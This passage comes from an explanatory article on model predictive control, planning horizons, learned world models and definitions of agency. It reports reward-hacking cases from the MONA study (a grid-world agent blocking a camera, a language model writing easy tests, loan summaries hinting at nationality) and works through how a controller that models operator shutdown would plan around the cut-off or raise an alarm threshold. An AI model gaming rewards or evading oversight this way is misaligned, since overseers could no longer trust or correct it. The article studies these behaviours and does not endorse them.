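For many plants, the horizon needed for such a guarantee is too long to be practical. Perez and colleagues add a tail of extra steps to the horizon and multiply the cost of those steps by a weight of at least $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the value for a horizon as long as the tail. The weighted tail replaces a specially designed terminal cost. A larger weight extends the guarantee to more starting states.

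### Running the tank for profit

So far, the tank's controller has followed a target someone else chose. Economic MPC drops the target and optimizes economic performance directly. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (2022) describes economic MPC as appealing for process control because of this.

Suppose each degree of temperature earns $1 per step and each kilowatt costs $3 per step. A kilowatt supplied for one step raises the temperature by 0.5 degrees at the next step, then by 0.45, then by 0.405, and so on. Over the whole future, that kilowatt earns $5, which is more than its $3 cost, so the most profitable policy is to hold the tank at its limit of 40 degrees. This takes 8 kW and makes a profit of $16 per step.

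With an eight-step horizon, the same kilowatt earns only $2.85 before the forecast ends, so the controller switches the heater off and leaves it off. The tank cools to the temperature of its surroundings. With a nine-step horizon, the kilowatt earns $3.06, so the controller heats the tank to 40 degrees and keeps it there at a profit.

A controller with a 30-step horizon also plans to switch the heater off for the last eight steps, because that heat would be useful only after the horizon. It never carries out those steps, because the horizon moves forward at every step. Control theorists call this pattern in the plan the turnpike property, after the American word for a toll motorway, which a driver on a long trip joins early and leaves only near the destination. Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer (2019), in *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal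 constraints*, show that the optimal plan in their setting comes close to the best steady state and stays there for several consecutive steps, and they use this to bound the controller's performance.

A terminal value corrects for the short horizon here too. A degree of heat left at the end would earn another $9 as it faded, and a controller that counts this $9 keeps the heater on even with a one-step horizon. But *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* notes that engineers have to redesign the terminal terms whenever the costs change, which is a reason to leave them out and accept a small loss that shrinks as the horizon grows.

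### Search length and aims

Early controllers used a short horizon because computers were slow. Nikolaou describes a 1968 controller for a distillation column that planned only one step ahead. Its designers, Rafal and Stevens, wrote that optimizing one step at a time might not give the best overall result, but that they did it because they could solve the problem in practice. Qin and Badgwell expected an infinite prediction horizon to become a standard feature of commercial products. Terminal costs, weighted tails and water values are all ways to make a finite plan account for what happens after it ends.

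AI researchers have done the same with learned models. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, developed for simulated robots, has a world model that forecasts an abstract summary of the robot's situation. It runs the MPC loop on this model, trying out many sequences of actions at each step. Hansen and colleagues observe that a plan which scores only the steps up to the horizon is unlikely to be best in the long run. So they add a learned value function, $Q$, a neural network that estimates all the reward still to come after the horizon:

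$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

Here $z_h$ is the forecast situation after $h$ steps, $a_h$ is the action, $R$ is the predicted reward, and $\gamma$ is now a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The last term is a terminal value.

The network learns this value from experience. Training moves its estimate for each situation towards the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. In the energy store, the first sale at 20 would raise the network's estimate of the value of energy at the end of the third hour. With more training, the higher estimate would spread back to the second hour and then to the first. A controller with a one-hour horizon would then hold on to its energy.

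TD-MPC2 did better overall than earlier methods across 104 simulated tasks, using the same settings for every task. A single larger version learned 80 tasks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind as of the mid-2020s, but counts reliability in deployment as an open problem.

A planner that searches only a short way ahead can still have long-term aims. It may simulate one second of movement and choose that movement for a reward that comes much later. Anyone assessing such a system needs to know both how long the horizon is and what the score includes at the end of it.

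A learned value function also weakens two of the advantages that MPC seemed to offer. The tank's terminal cost satisfies an inequality that an engineer can check, but nothing guarantees that a trained network will do the same. People can also read the objective in MPC, whereas in TD-MPC2 much of the difference between plans' scores comes from the network's weights. The network learned to estimate value from a reward that people specified, but its estimates may be wrong in ways that are hard to find by inspection.

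### Leaving the future out on purpose

The opposing argument is correct but incomplete. Without a terminal term, effects beyond the horizon don't count toward a plan's score. The three-hour controller gives the same score to any two plans that differ only in the fourth hour, so it has no reason to store energy for that hour. An AI planner that scored only the next hour would likewise have no reason to acquire money or computers that would become useful next year. But, like the car heading for the wall, it would also have no reason to avoid harm that came after the hour.

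Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this indifference deliberately. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and an overseer's approval, $r^A$:

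$$\text{chosen action} = \arg\max_a \;\big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. It serves as a terminal value, except that it comes from the overseer's foresight instead of observed results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement.

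Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly in a small grid world. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it has seen one box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Blocking the camera earns no immediate points, so an agent that optimized one step at a time, using accurate approval, pushed in a single box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating.

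In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing the expected answers into a program. It also doesn't rule out long-term goals that a model has acquired in some other way. A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

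The source of the approval mattered as much as the horizon. In one task, a model had to summarize each loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the actual result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The model went back to cheating by hinting at the nationality through the summary's tone, even though it was still optimizing only one step. TD-MPC2's value function also learns from results, so adding one like it to a short-sighted system would restore the incentive that MONA removes.

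## Measuring, replanning and the question of agency

Whatever its horizon, an MPC controller carries out one step of its plan, then measures the plant again and replans. This lets it correct for model errors and unforeseen disturbances. Repeated measuring and replanning also produces behaviour that looks a lot like pursuing a goal, so it matters whether the controllers behind MPC's good record count as agents.

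### A heater stronger than the model

Suppose the tank's real heater adds 0.6 degrees per kilowatt at each step, while the model still has 0.5. Near the target, the optimizer picks the power that makes its next forecast exactly 38:

$$u = \frac{38 - 0.9x}{0.5}$$

If the controller measures and replans at every step but never corrects its forecasts, the real tank follows

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9x + 0.6u = 45.6 - 0.18x$$

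and settles at $45.6/1.18$, or 38.64 degrees. There the controller sends 6.44 kW, forecasts 38, reads 38.64, and sends 6.44 kW again. Replanning keeps the error from growing, but the same error comes back at every step.

If the controller adds its last forecast error, 0.64 degrees, to its next forecast, it cuts the power to 5.15 kW and the tank drops to 37.87 degrees. The next readings are 38.16, 37.91 and 38.06, and the tank settles at exactly 38 with the heater at 6.33 kW. The model still has the wrong number and underestimates every temperature by 0.63 degrees, but the correction adds 0.63 back.

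Pannocchia, Gabiccini and Artoni give a short proof that this works in general in *Offset-free MPC explained*. If the loop has settled, the correction has stopped changing, so the corrected forecast must equal the measurement. The input has also stopped changing, so the corrected forecast must equal the target. The measurement therefore equals the target, however wrong the model is.

The weak point is the assumption that the loop will settle. Pannocchia and colleagues say it is very hard to establish when this happens, and that almost all the available methods assume it does. *Offset-free model predictive control* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) gave the first general stability results for nonlinear models.

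On the tank, correction makes settling harder because a high reading lowers the power twice, once through the measured temperature and once through the correction. With no penalty on moves, the corrected controller settles only if the real heater is less than about 1.36 times as strong as the model's. The uncorrected controller settles with a heater up to about 2.1 times as strong, but at the wrong temperature. A move penalty makes settling easier, which is why the controller in the earlier example could handle a heater three times as strong.

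A controller that plans changes in power, instead of the power itself, still needs a term that estimates the disturbance. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, 2026) describes the belief that planning changes removes the error automatically as a common misconception. *Disturbance Models for Offset-free Model Predictive Control* (Pannocchia, 2003) shows that one disturbance term for each output the operators care about may be too few, while one for each measured output is enough. A column with three thermometers would get three terms, even if only one of the temperatures had a target.

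### Errors that measurement cannot repair

The correction works only if the error reaches an instrument soon, the instrument is right, and the controller can still do something about it.

Some instruments, such as chemical analyzers, may report less often than the controller acts. Qin and Badgwell write that the controller usually leaves the correction unchanged until a new reading arrives. If too many steps pass without one, the controller stops controlling the output that instrument measures.

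The standard industrial correction also assumes that the error will stay the same size. Suppose a vessel has an unnoticed leak and loses a centimetre of liquid per step. The controller shifts its forecasts to match the latest level, but its model doesn't include the leak, so it forecasts that the level will hold. It adds just enough liquid to reach the target, and the vessel ends every step a centimetre low. Qin and Badgwell explain that this correction fails for plants whose outputs keep rising or falling. For these plants, DMC-plus needed an extra setting that was in effect a guess at how much of the error would keep accumulating, and its control was often poor when the readings were noisy.

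A faulty instrument is worse, because the correction adjusts the forecasts to fit the reading. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the controller brings the reading to 38 when the tank is actually at 40. The corrected forecasts then match the readings, so the controller's data show no sign of a fault. Most of the products in the survey could detect an instrument that had failed completely, but not one that had drifted within its normal range.

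A controller cannot undo some errors even if it detects them immediately. Suppose that above 45 degrees a reaction starts in the liquid and adds 6 degrees per step. One bad step takes the tank to 46. After the next measurement the controller switches the heater off, but the temperature still rises to 47.4, then 48.7, and on towards 60. A controller that delivers too much insulin cannot undo that error either.

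Software can reach that point very quickly. In 2012 a fault in the trading systems of Knight Capital, an American firm, sent many unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes this as unsurprising, because a high-frequency trading firm can't have many people checking decisions, so losses mount before anyone works out what is wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists sending an email, spending money and deleting a database among the actions a software agent may be able to take. A later measurement may show that each was a mistake, but it can't undo a sent email. Replanning also helps robots that plan with learned world models, but only with errors that a later step can fix.

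### A target that the loop defends

Neither the tank's equation nor the optimizer pursues a goal by itself. The optimizer only finds the lowest point of whatever function someone gives it, and the same routine could plan a delivery route.

When the predictor and optimizer are connected to a heater and a thermometer, they can keep a tank at 38 °C as conditions change, which neither can do alone. If the heater ages and loses a fifth of its strength, a controller with forecast correction raises the power from 7.6 to 9.5 kW and the tank stays at 38 °C, even though the controller was given no information about ageing. It would also compensate for a missing lid or a cold night, up to the limit of the heater's power.

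Holden Karnofsky, whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length, distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximize some quantity. A tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. By this definition, the same software can be either. Qin and Badgwell describe engineers testing a new MPC controller's predictions with the loop open and then closing the loop, at which point the controller becomes an agent. Google's cooling system likewise became an agent when it moved from recommendations to direct control. The essay argues that commercial pressure pushes tools to become agents because people want the result more than the advice.

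### MPC against published definitions of an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this helps them predict its behaviour, regardless of how the system works inside. He called this the intentional stance. According to *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain this stance. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" describe a thermostat about equally simply.

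Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. One set of hypotheses describes the system as a device, by a rule from inputs to outputs. The other describes it as an agent, by a function that it optimizes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses give to the observed behaviour. In one version, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. If the best goal is 10 bits shorter than the best rule and both fit equally well, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of an agent.

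The tank's controller is a borderline case here. With an accurate model, it always sends the same power as the rule

$$u = 76 - 1.8x, \quad \text{held between 0 and 10 kW}$$

which contains no forecast and no search. Nobody watching the heater could tell the two apart. For the olefins controller, with its hundreds of inputs and outputs, the equivalent rule would be enormous, while the targets and limits would fit in a table. Anyone trying to guess its next move would do better to start from the table.

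#### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a system can pass a test by accident if the test considers only what the system actually does. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

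Their example is a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they consider the training process an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

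MPC falls in between. If someone swaps the tank's heater for a cooler and changes 0.5 to −0.5 in the model, the optimizer derives the rule $1.8x - 76$ instead of $76 - 1.8x$, whereas a thermostat would need someone to write it a new rule. But if nobody updates the model, the controller runs the cooler at full power on a cold tank and makes it colder. Forecast correction doesn't help, just as it didn't with the earlier model in which the heater cooled the tank. So a controller with a fixed model passes the test when someone updates the model for it. One that refits its model while running, as the commercial product Connoisseur could, might pass unaided.

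In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on this definition with "functional agency", which requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say a thermostat has no outcome model and doesn't adapt, whereas a self-driving car models how steering and braking affect its position, and does adapt. MPC has that kind of model by construction. Miehling and colleagues add that functional agency is freedom to choose means, and doesn't require a system to choose its own ends.

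#### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number, which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimizes some goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

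If the tank's heater had eleven settings, from 0 to 10 kW in whole kilowatts, a controller that always picked the single best one would score $\ln 11$, or 2.4, for each decision. It would score zero for tomorrow's weather, because the measure is zero for anything a system cannot affect. But a thermostat that always made the better of its two choices would also get its maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the investigator's choice of variables. Every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the range of possible goals is wide enough.

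#### Definitions that MPC fails

Stricter definitions of agency exclude MPC. *A Matter of Time* (2026), for example, starts from biology and doesn't count goals assigned by someone else. An operator set the tank's 38-degree target, so the controller doesn't meet this definition.

Another obstacle to seeing an MPC controller as an agent is its lack of commitment, since it reconsiders every permitted option at every step. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom an intention is a commitment that limits later deliberation. Someone who intends to catch a train, for example, doesn't reconsider the whole day every minute.

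In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems on commitment over time, purpose, foresight, volition and coherence. MPC would do well on foresight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the scale for purpose, where a level 0 system is purely reactive and a level 1 system can restate its goal but is easily redirected. The tank's controller is near the bottom of that scale because anyone with access to it can redirect it by typing another number.

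### How much the label settles

By several of these definitions, MPC is an agent or close to one. One objection is that the definitions are too generous. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20". They argue that every judgement of agency depends on prior choices, such as where the system ends and what counts as adapting. For the tank, Kenton and colleagues' test gives a different result if the system includes the engineer who updates the model than if it is the software alone.

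*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a measure like MacDermott and colleagues' is still useful because the goal it assumes is explicit. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to relying on behaviour at all, since very different mechanisms can behave alike, and the tank's one-line rule is a small example of this.

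None of this is much evidence about danger. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls goal-directedness a crucial requirement for the most dangerous scenarios involving AI smarter than people. Harmless systems can also be goal-directed, and thermostats meet some versions of the requirement.

The tests do weaken one argument for MPC as a precedent, though. The closed loop has a goal, in about as plain a sense as any machine can, and it corrects for disturbances nobody listed in order to reach it. MPC's harmlessness must therefore come from something other than the lack of a goal, so we can't assume on that basis that an AI system built on the same plan would inherit it.

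### Switching it off

MPC controllers have goals, but they don't resist when operators override them, which happens routinely. By contrast, one worry about advanced AI is that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Veto Variable* accordingly treats human override as a setback for any goal-directed agent.

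Suppose the tank has a second heater of the same strength, and the controller holds 38 degrees with 3.8 kW from each. An operator switches the second heater to manual and turns it down to 1 kW. As Qin and Badgwell describe, the software checks at the start of each calculation which inputs it may use, so it now treats the second heater as a disturbance. The new problem has one unknown:

$$0.9 \times 38 + 0.5u + 0.5 \times 1 = 38$$

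The answer is 6.6 kW, and the controller sends it to the first heater. If the operator takes over both heaters, the controller has no inputs left to set.

The controller does work against the operator if the operator turned the second heater down to cool the tank, because it turns the first heater up to compensate. To get a cooler tank, the operator has to change the target or take manual control of both heaters. The controller acts to keep the tank at the target temperature, but it does nothing to stop the operator from taking the heaters away from it.

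Losing part of the plant can still cause trouble, for reasons unrelated to resistance. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulation of a refinery's catalytic cracker in which an oxygen analyzer failed, leaving the controller to manage two temperatures that respond to the inputs in nearly the same way. Controlling them separately takes huge, erratic moves. A supervisory routine detected this and stopped controlling one of the temperatures. With the routine turned off, the controller's moves became unacceptable.

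#### The missing equation

The objective that Qin and Badgwell give for the commercial products scores only inputs and outputs, and has no term for operators. That alone doesn't explain why controllers don't resist being shut down, since a controller could avoid a shutdown just to keep its outputs on target. But it would have to forecast the shutdown to do this.

Let $m$ be 1 when the controller has the heater and 0 when it doesn't. The software reads $m$ at the start of each calculation and then plans as if

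$$m_{j+1} = m_j$$

for every possible plan. No plan makes a shutdown more or less likely in the forecast, so the prospect of one cannot affect which plan scores best. In the real plant, the controller's moves certainly affect the operator, who will take over if the moves look dangerous. The connection exists in the control room but not in the model.

Adding it takes one line. In the earlier example with a single heater and the tank at 20 degrees, the best three-step plan is full power throughout, with a score of 474. If the model also includes the operator cutting the heater off after any step above 9 kW, full power gives 23 degrees, then 20.7, then 18.6, and its score worsens to about 899. The best plan becomes 9, 9 and 10 kW, with a score of 531. This plan exceeds 9 kW only in the last step, where the cut-off would come after the horizon. The controller carries out only the first step of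 each plan, so it keeps sending 9 kW and never triggers the cut-off while the tank warms up.

Nobody changed the objective or told the controller to stay switched on. The result here is probably what the operator wanted, since the heater stays at or below 9 kW. But if the controller could also set the operator's alarm threshold, and the operator acted only on the alarm, the same calculation would favour raising the threshold and running the heater at full power.

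Refinery engineers left this equation out because they were modelling how valves affect temperatures and didn't need to model the operator's habits. They didn't omit it as a safety measure. A general predictor trained on records of people could contain the equation without anyone deciding to include it.

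## What happens when a planner searches a learned model

In linear MPC, standard software finds the single best plan, so running the optimizer for longer doesn't change the answer. When the prediction model is a neural network, the score the planner minimizes can have many local minima, and planners usually look for a good one by trial and error. Some of the plans they try have good forecasts only because the model is wrong about them, and choosing one of those is called model exploitation.

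### Why the best forecast tends to be too good

Suppose that many plans would all leave the tank 5 degrees from its target, and that the model's forecasts of this distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If a planner picks the plan with the best forecast out of 10, that forecast will on average be about 1.5 degrees too optimistic. The average error rises to about 2.5 degrees with 100 plans and 3.9 with 10,000.

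Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It does no harm here, because the plans are equally good, and it does little harm when plans differ by much more than the model's errors. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a bound for a planner that picks the best forecast among $n$ plans:

$$\text{average true cost of the chosen plan} \;-\; \text{lowest true cost} \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

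Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the model's errors. The bound assumes that these errors are independent of the plans' true costs and that the list of plans is fixed before any are scored. Planning with a learned model tends to break both assumptions. The model is usually least accurate on plans unlike those in its training data, many of which have high true costs. Most planners also use the scores so far to decide which plans to try next.

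### The cross-entropy method

The most common of these planners uses the cross-entropy method. It starts with a bell curve for each number in the plan and draws, say, 300 random plans from the curves. The model forecasts the result of each plan. The planner scores the forecasts, keeps the best 30 plans, and adjusts each curve's centre and width to match them. Then it draws 300 new plans from the adjusted curves and repeats the process. After 30 rounds the curves are usually narrow, and the planner returns their centres as its plan.

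When the tank is at 38 degrees and the plan is only one step long, the right answer is 7.6 kW. Suppose the first round tries 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 kW and keeps the best two, 7 and 9. The next curve is then centred at 8. If the second round tries 6.8, 7.4, 7.7, 8.3 and 9.1 kW, the best two are 7.4 and 7.7, and the centre moves to 7.55.

The method needs only forecasts from the model, so it works with almost any kind of model. But errors can build up from round to round, because if the 30 surviving plans include some with overly favorable forecasts, the next round will contain more plans like them.

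### Longer searches, worse plans

Most studies carry out only the search's final plan. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, also ran the plans from earlier rounds in a simulator to see how the search's best guess changed. They used published world models that forecast a numerical summary of a camera image. The goal is also an image, and the search scores each plan mostly by the distance between the forecast summary and the goal image's summary.

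In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60. The forecast cost fell throughout. The success rate declined less in the Cube task, where a robot arm moves a cube, and in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

| Task | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Solved problems lost | Lost with actions clipped |
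|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 7% | 1% |

The "lost" columns count problems that an earlier round's plan solved but the final plan did not. On Wall, the search found a working plan for 122 problems but ended with a failing one for 64 of them. Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans' forecasts for 61 of the Wall problems and 21 of the Cube problems, and the failing plan had the better forecast every time.

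They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, some with a different sampling planner called MPPI (model predictive path integral control). Seven combinations failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had previously solved. The other six failed on at most 8%, and two of those failed on none, so exploitation depends heavily on the model and the task.

#### The cause on Wall

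The Wall model had learned from mislabelled data. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but its recorded position changed by only one. The model therefore underestimated by half how far each action would move the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data had the same fault. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5% and success rose to 0.82.

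The forecasts also became less useful as the search went on. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in forecast cost between two plans was real. By round 20, only 44% was real, and the rest was model error.

#### Limits and warning signs

Clipping every action to the range found in the training data, much as engineers limit a heater's power, cut the losses only to 37% on Wall and made no difference on Cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside that range before clipping. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model forecast wrongly, which no limit on single actions can rule out.

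Another precaution is to look for signs that a forecast is unreliable. Tian and colleagues tested how well several measures separated failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The forecast cost scored 0.51 on Wall. The distance from the forecast end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47, and no measure based on the forecast scored above 0.63 on either Wall or Cube. This makes sense because the search had selected plans whose forecasts ended at the goal, which is an ordinary state. Aspen Target's model confidence index also relied on distance from the training data, so a similar index applied to these forecasts would have given little warning.

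#### What replanning recovers

On Wall, the agent solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% when it could see the result and plan a second time. Each of these searches stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, so the figures can't be compared with the 39% from 30-round searches. On Cube, replanning raised the success rate from 64% to 70%.

In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted failures after each plan in 600 episodes of Wall and a similar maze task. The standard planner had failed in 179 episodes after its first plan but in only 33 after its third. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, replanning reduced one model's failures only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

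### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' repair uses the fact that a plan's actions have to match its forecast. They trained a small network to look at two consecutive states from the training data and estimate the total of the actions between them. They then applied it to the forecast states of each candidate plan. If the forecast shows the agent moving as far as 5 units of action would take it, but the plan contains 10, the plan is suspect. The planner adds a penalty for the mismatch:

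$$\text{score} = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$$

Here $\hat c(a)$ is the forecast cost of plan $a$, $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The network estimates a total because the world models forecast only one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five actions lead to the same state.

After 30 rounds, this check raised success from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall, from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.81 on TwoRoom. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. With the MPPI planner and another world model, success on Wall rose from 0.56 to 0.94.

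The check did not help where there was little exploitation. On PushT it lowered one model's success rate from 0.67 to 0.52, and Tian and colleagues recommend against adding it to such planners. A longer search may also make the check less effective. On Wall, the success rate with the check was 0.76 after 30 rounds but 0.65 after 60. Because the penalty is part of the score, the search may eventually find bad plans that also pass the check.

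### When the search is the problem

A learned planner can fail without exploiting errors in its model. Jia and colleagues separated two causes of failure by using the model to score known solutions to tasks. If the known solution has a better forecast than anything the planner tried, the planner failed because its search missed good plans. If the planner's failing choice has the better forecast, the failure comes from the model, which ranked the two plans wrongly.

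On PushT, the known solution had the better forecast in 17 of 20 failures, so a better search would probably have helped. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had the better forecast. The scoring rule worked well there on pictures of what actually happened, separating successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.54 on the model's forecasts of those pictures.

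The right remedy depends on whether the search or the model caused the failure. Searching four times as many plans improved real results only on tasks where the search had been the problem. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues solved 127 of 168 new tasks without the model, by averaging the 30 recorded demonstrations that best matched each task and carrying out the result. When they used the model to choose among demonstrations, they solved at most 87. Changing the model can also change the cause of failure. When they stored the PushT models' numbers less precisely, model errors became the cause of most failures.

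Yin and colleagues attribute at least 55% of the failures in their benchmarks to the planner. The models they tested take in actions five at a time, but the standard planner draws each of the five at random, so the five tend to cancel out and the agent explores very little. Drawing one action and repeating it five times cut the failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. But Yin and colleagues count a failure as the planner's whenever another planner could have avoided it with the same model. That includes failures caused by exploitation, so the 55% doesn't show that exploitation is rare.

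A planner's own records contain only forecasts, so you can't tell from them which problem the planner has. Tian and colleagues needed a simulator to find out, and Jia and colleagues needed known solutions, but a company checking a business plan would have neither.

### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies exploitation mathematically. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, earns on average in reality, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the model forecasts. The model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round:

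$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

In the earlier example of running the tank for profit, each extra kilowatt cost $3 and eventually earned $5. A model that halved the heater's effect would forecast earnings of only $2.50, and so would wrongly rank "heater off" above "heater on".

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains at least one policy and all small variations on it. On such a set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order. The only other exception is when all the policies are equally good, either in reality or according to the model.

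Small adjustments to a policy show why. One direction of adjustment raises the real reward fastest, and one raises the forecast reward fastest. If these directions differ, some small adjustment raises the forecast while lowering the real reward, so the model wrongly ranks the new policy above the old one. If they agree everywhere, the real and forecast rewards rank policies the same way, though this takes more work to prove. The theorem holds even when the set contains only nearly optimal policies. Restricting the planner to a short list of policies may still leave a pair that the model ranks wrongly.

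The theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The difference might be tiny, and the planner might never come across it. A more useful result allows for errors up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and asks when the model can never get a pair wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in its forecast. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and with a discount factor $\gamma$ the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest difference between the true and forecast probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions. No such mistake is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

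$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the tolerance is one step's maximum reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), this simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model error of 0.01 allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. So for a planner to look about nine times further ahead within this tolerance, the model error has to be a hundred times smaller.

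The formula applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions and a discount on later rewards. Robot arms and camera images fit that description only with approximation. The formula also uses the model's largest error over all states and actions. In a deterministic world, a model that forecasts a single outcome and gets even one next state wrong has a $\delta$ of 1 and a safe horizon of 2 steps, however accurate it is elsewhere. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how horizon and accuracy trade off than for setting the horizon of a real controller.

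### Training and planning remedies

Some planners follow the model's gradient instead of sampling. They calculate which small change to the plan would improve the forecast most, make that change and repeat. This is much faster than the cross-entropy method, but errors in the model can directly affect which changes the planner makes.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed such a search at 720 points in a simulated maze. The plan's true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of the search and was 23.4 after 90 steps. The model's forecast of that error kept falling, and the gap between the forecast and true errors nearly doubled, to 16.7.

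The same model was still useful for comparing plans that no search had optimized against it. Given eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Given eight plans from the gradient search, it picked the best one 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore had a second network, trained on recorded movements, propose 100 plans, and used the world model only to choose among them. The chosen plans had a true error of 20.2, lower than the gradient search reached at any of the lengths tested.

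Another remedy is to retrain the model on the planner's own mistakes. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran their gradient planner's proposals in a simulator and added the simulator's results to the training data. They also tried adversarial training, which slightly changes the state and action in each recorded example in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded result anyway. The table gives success rates with replanning.

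| Task | Gradient search, original model | Retrained on the planner's proposals | Adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
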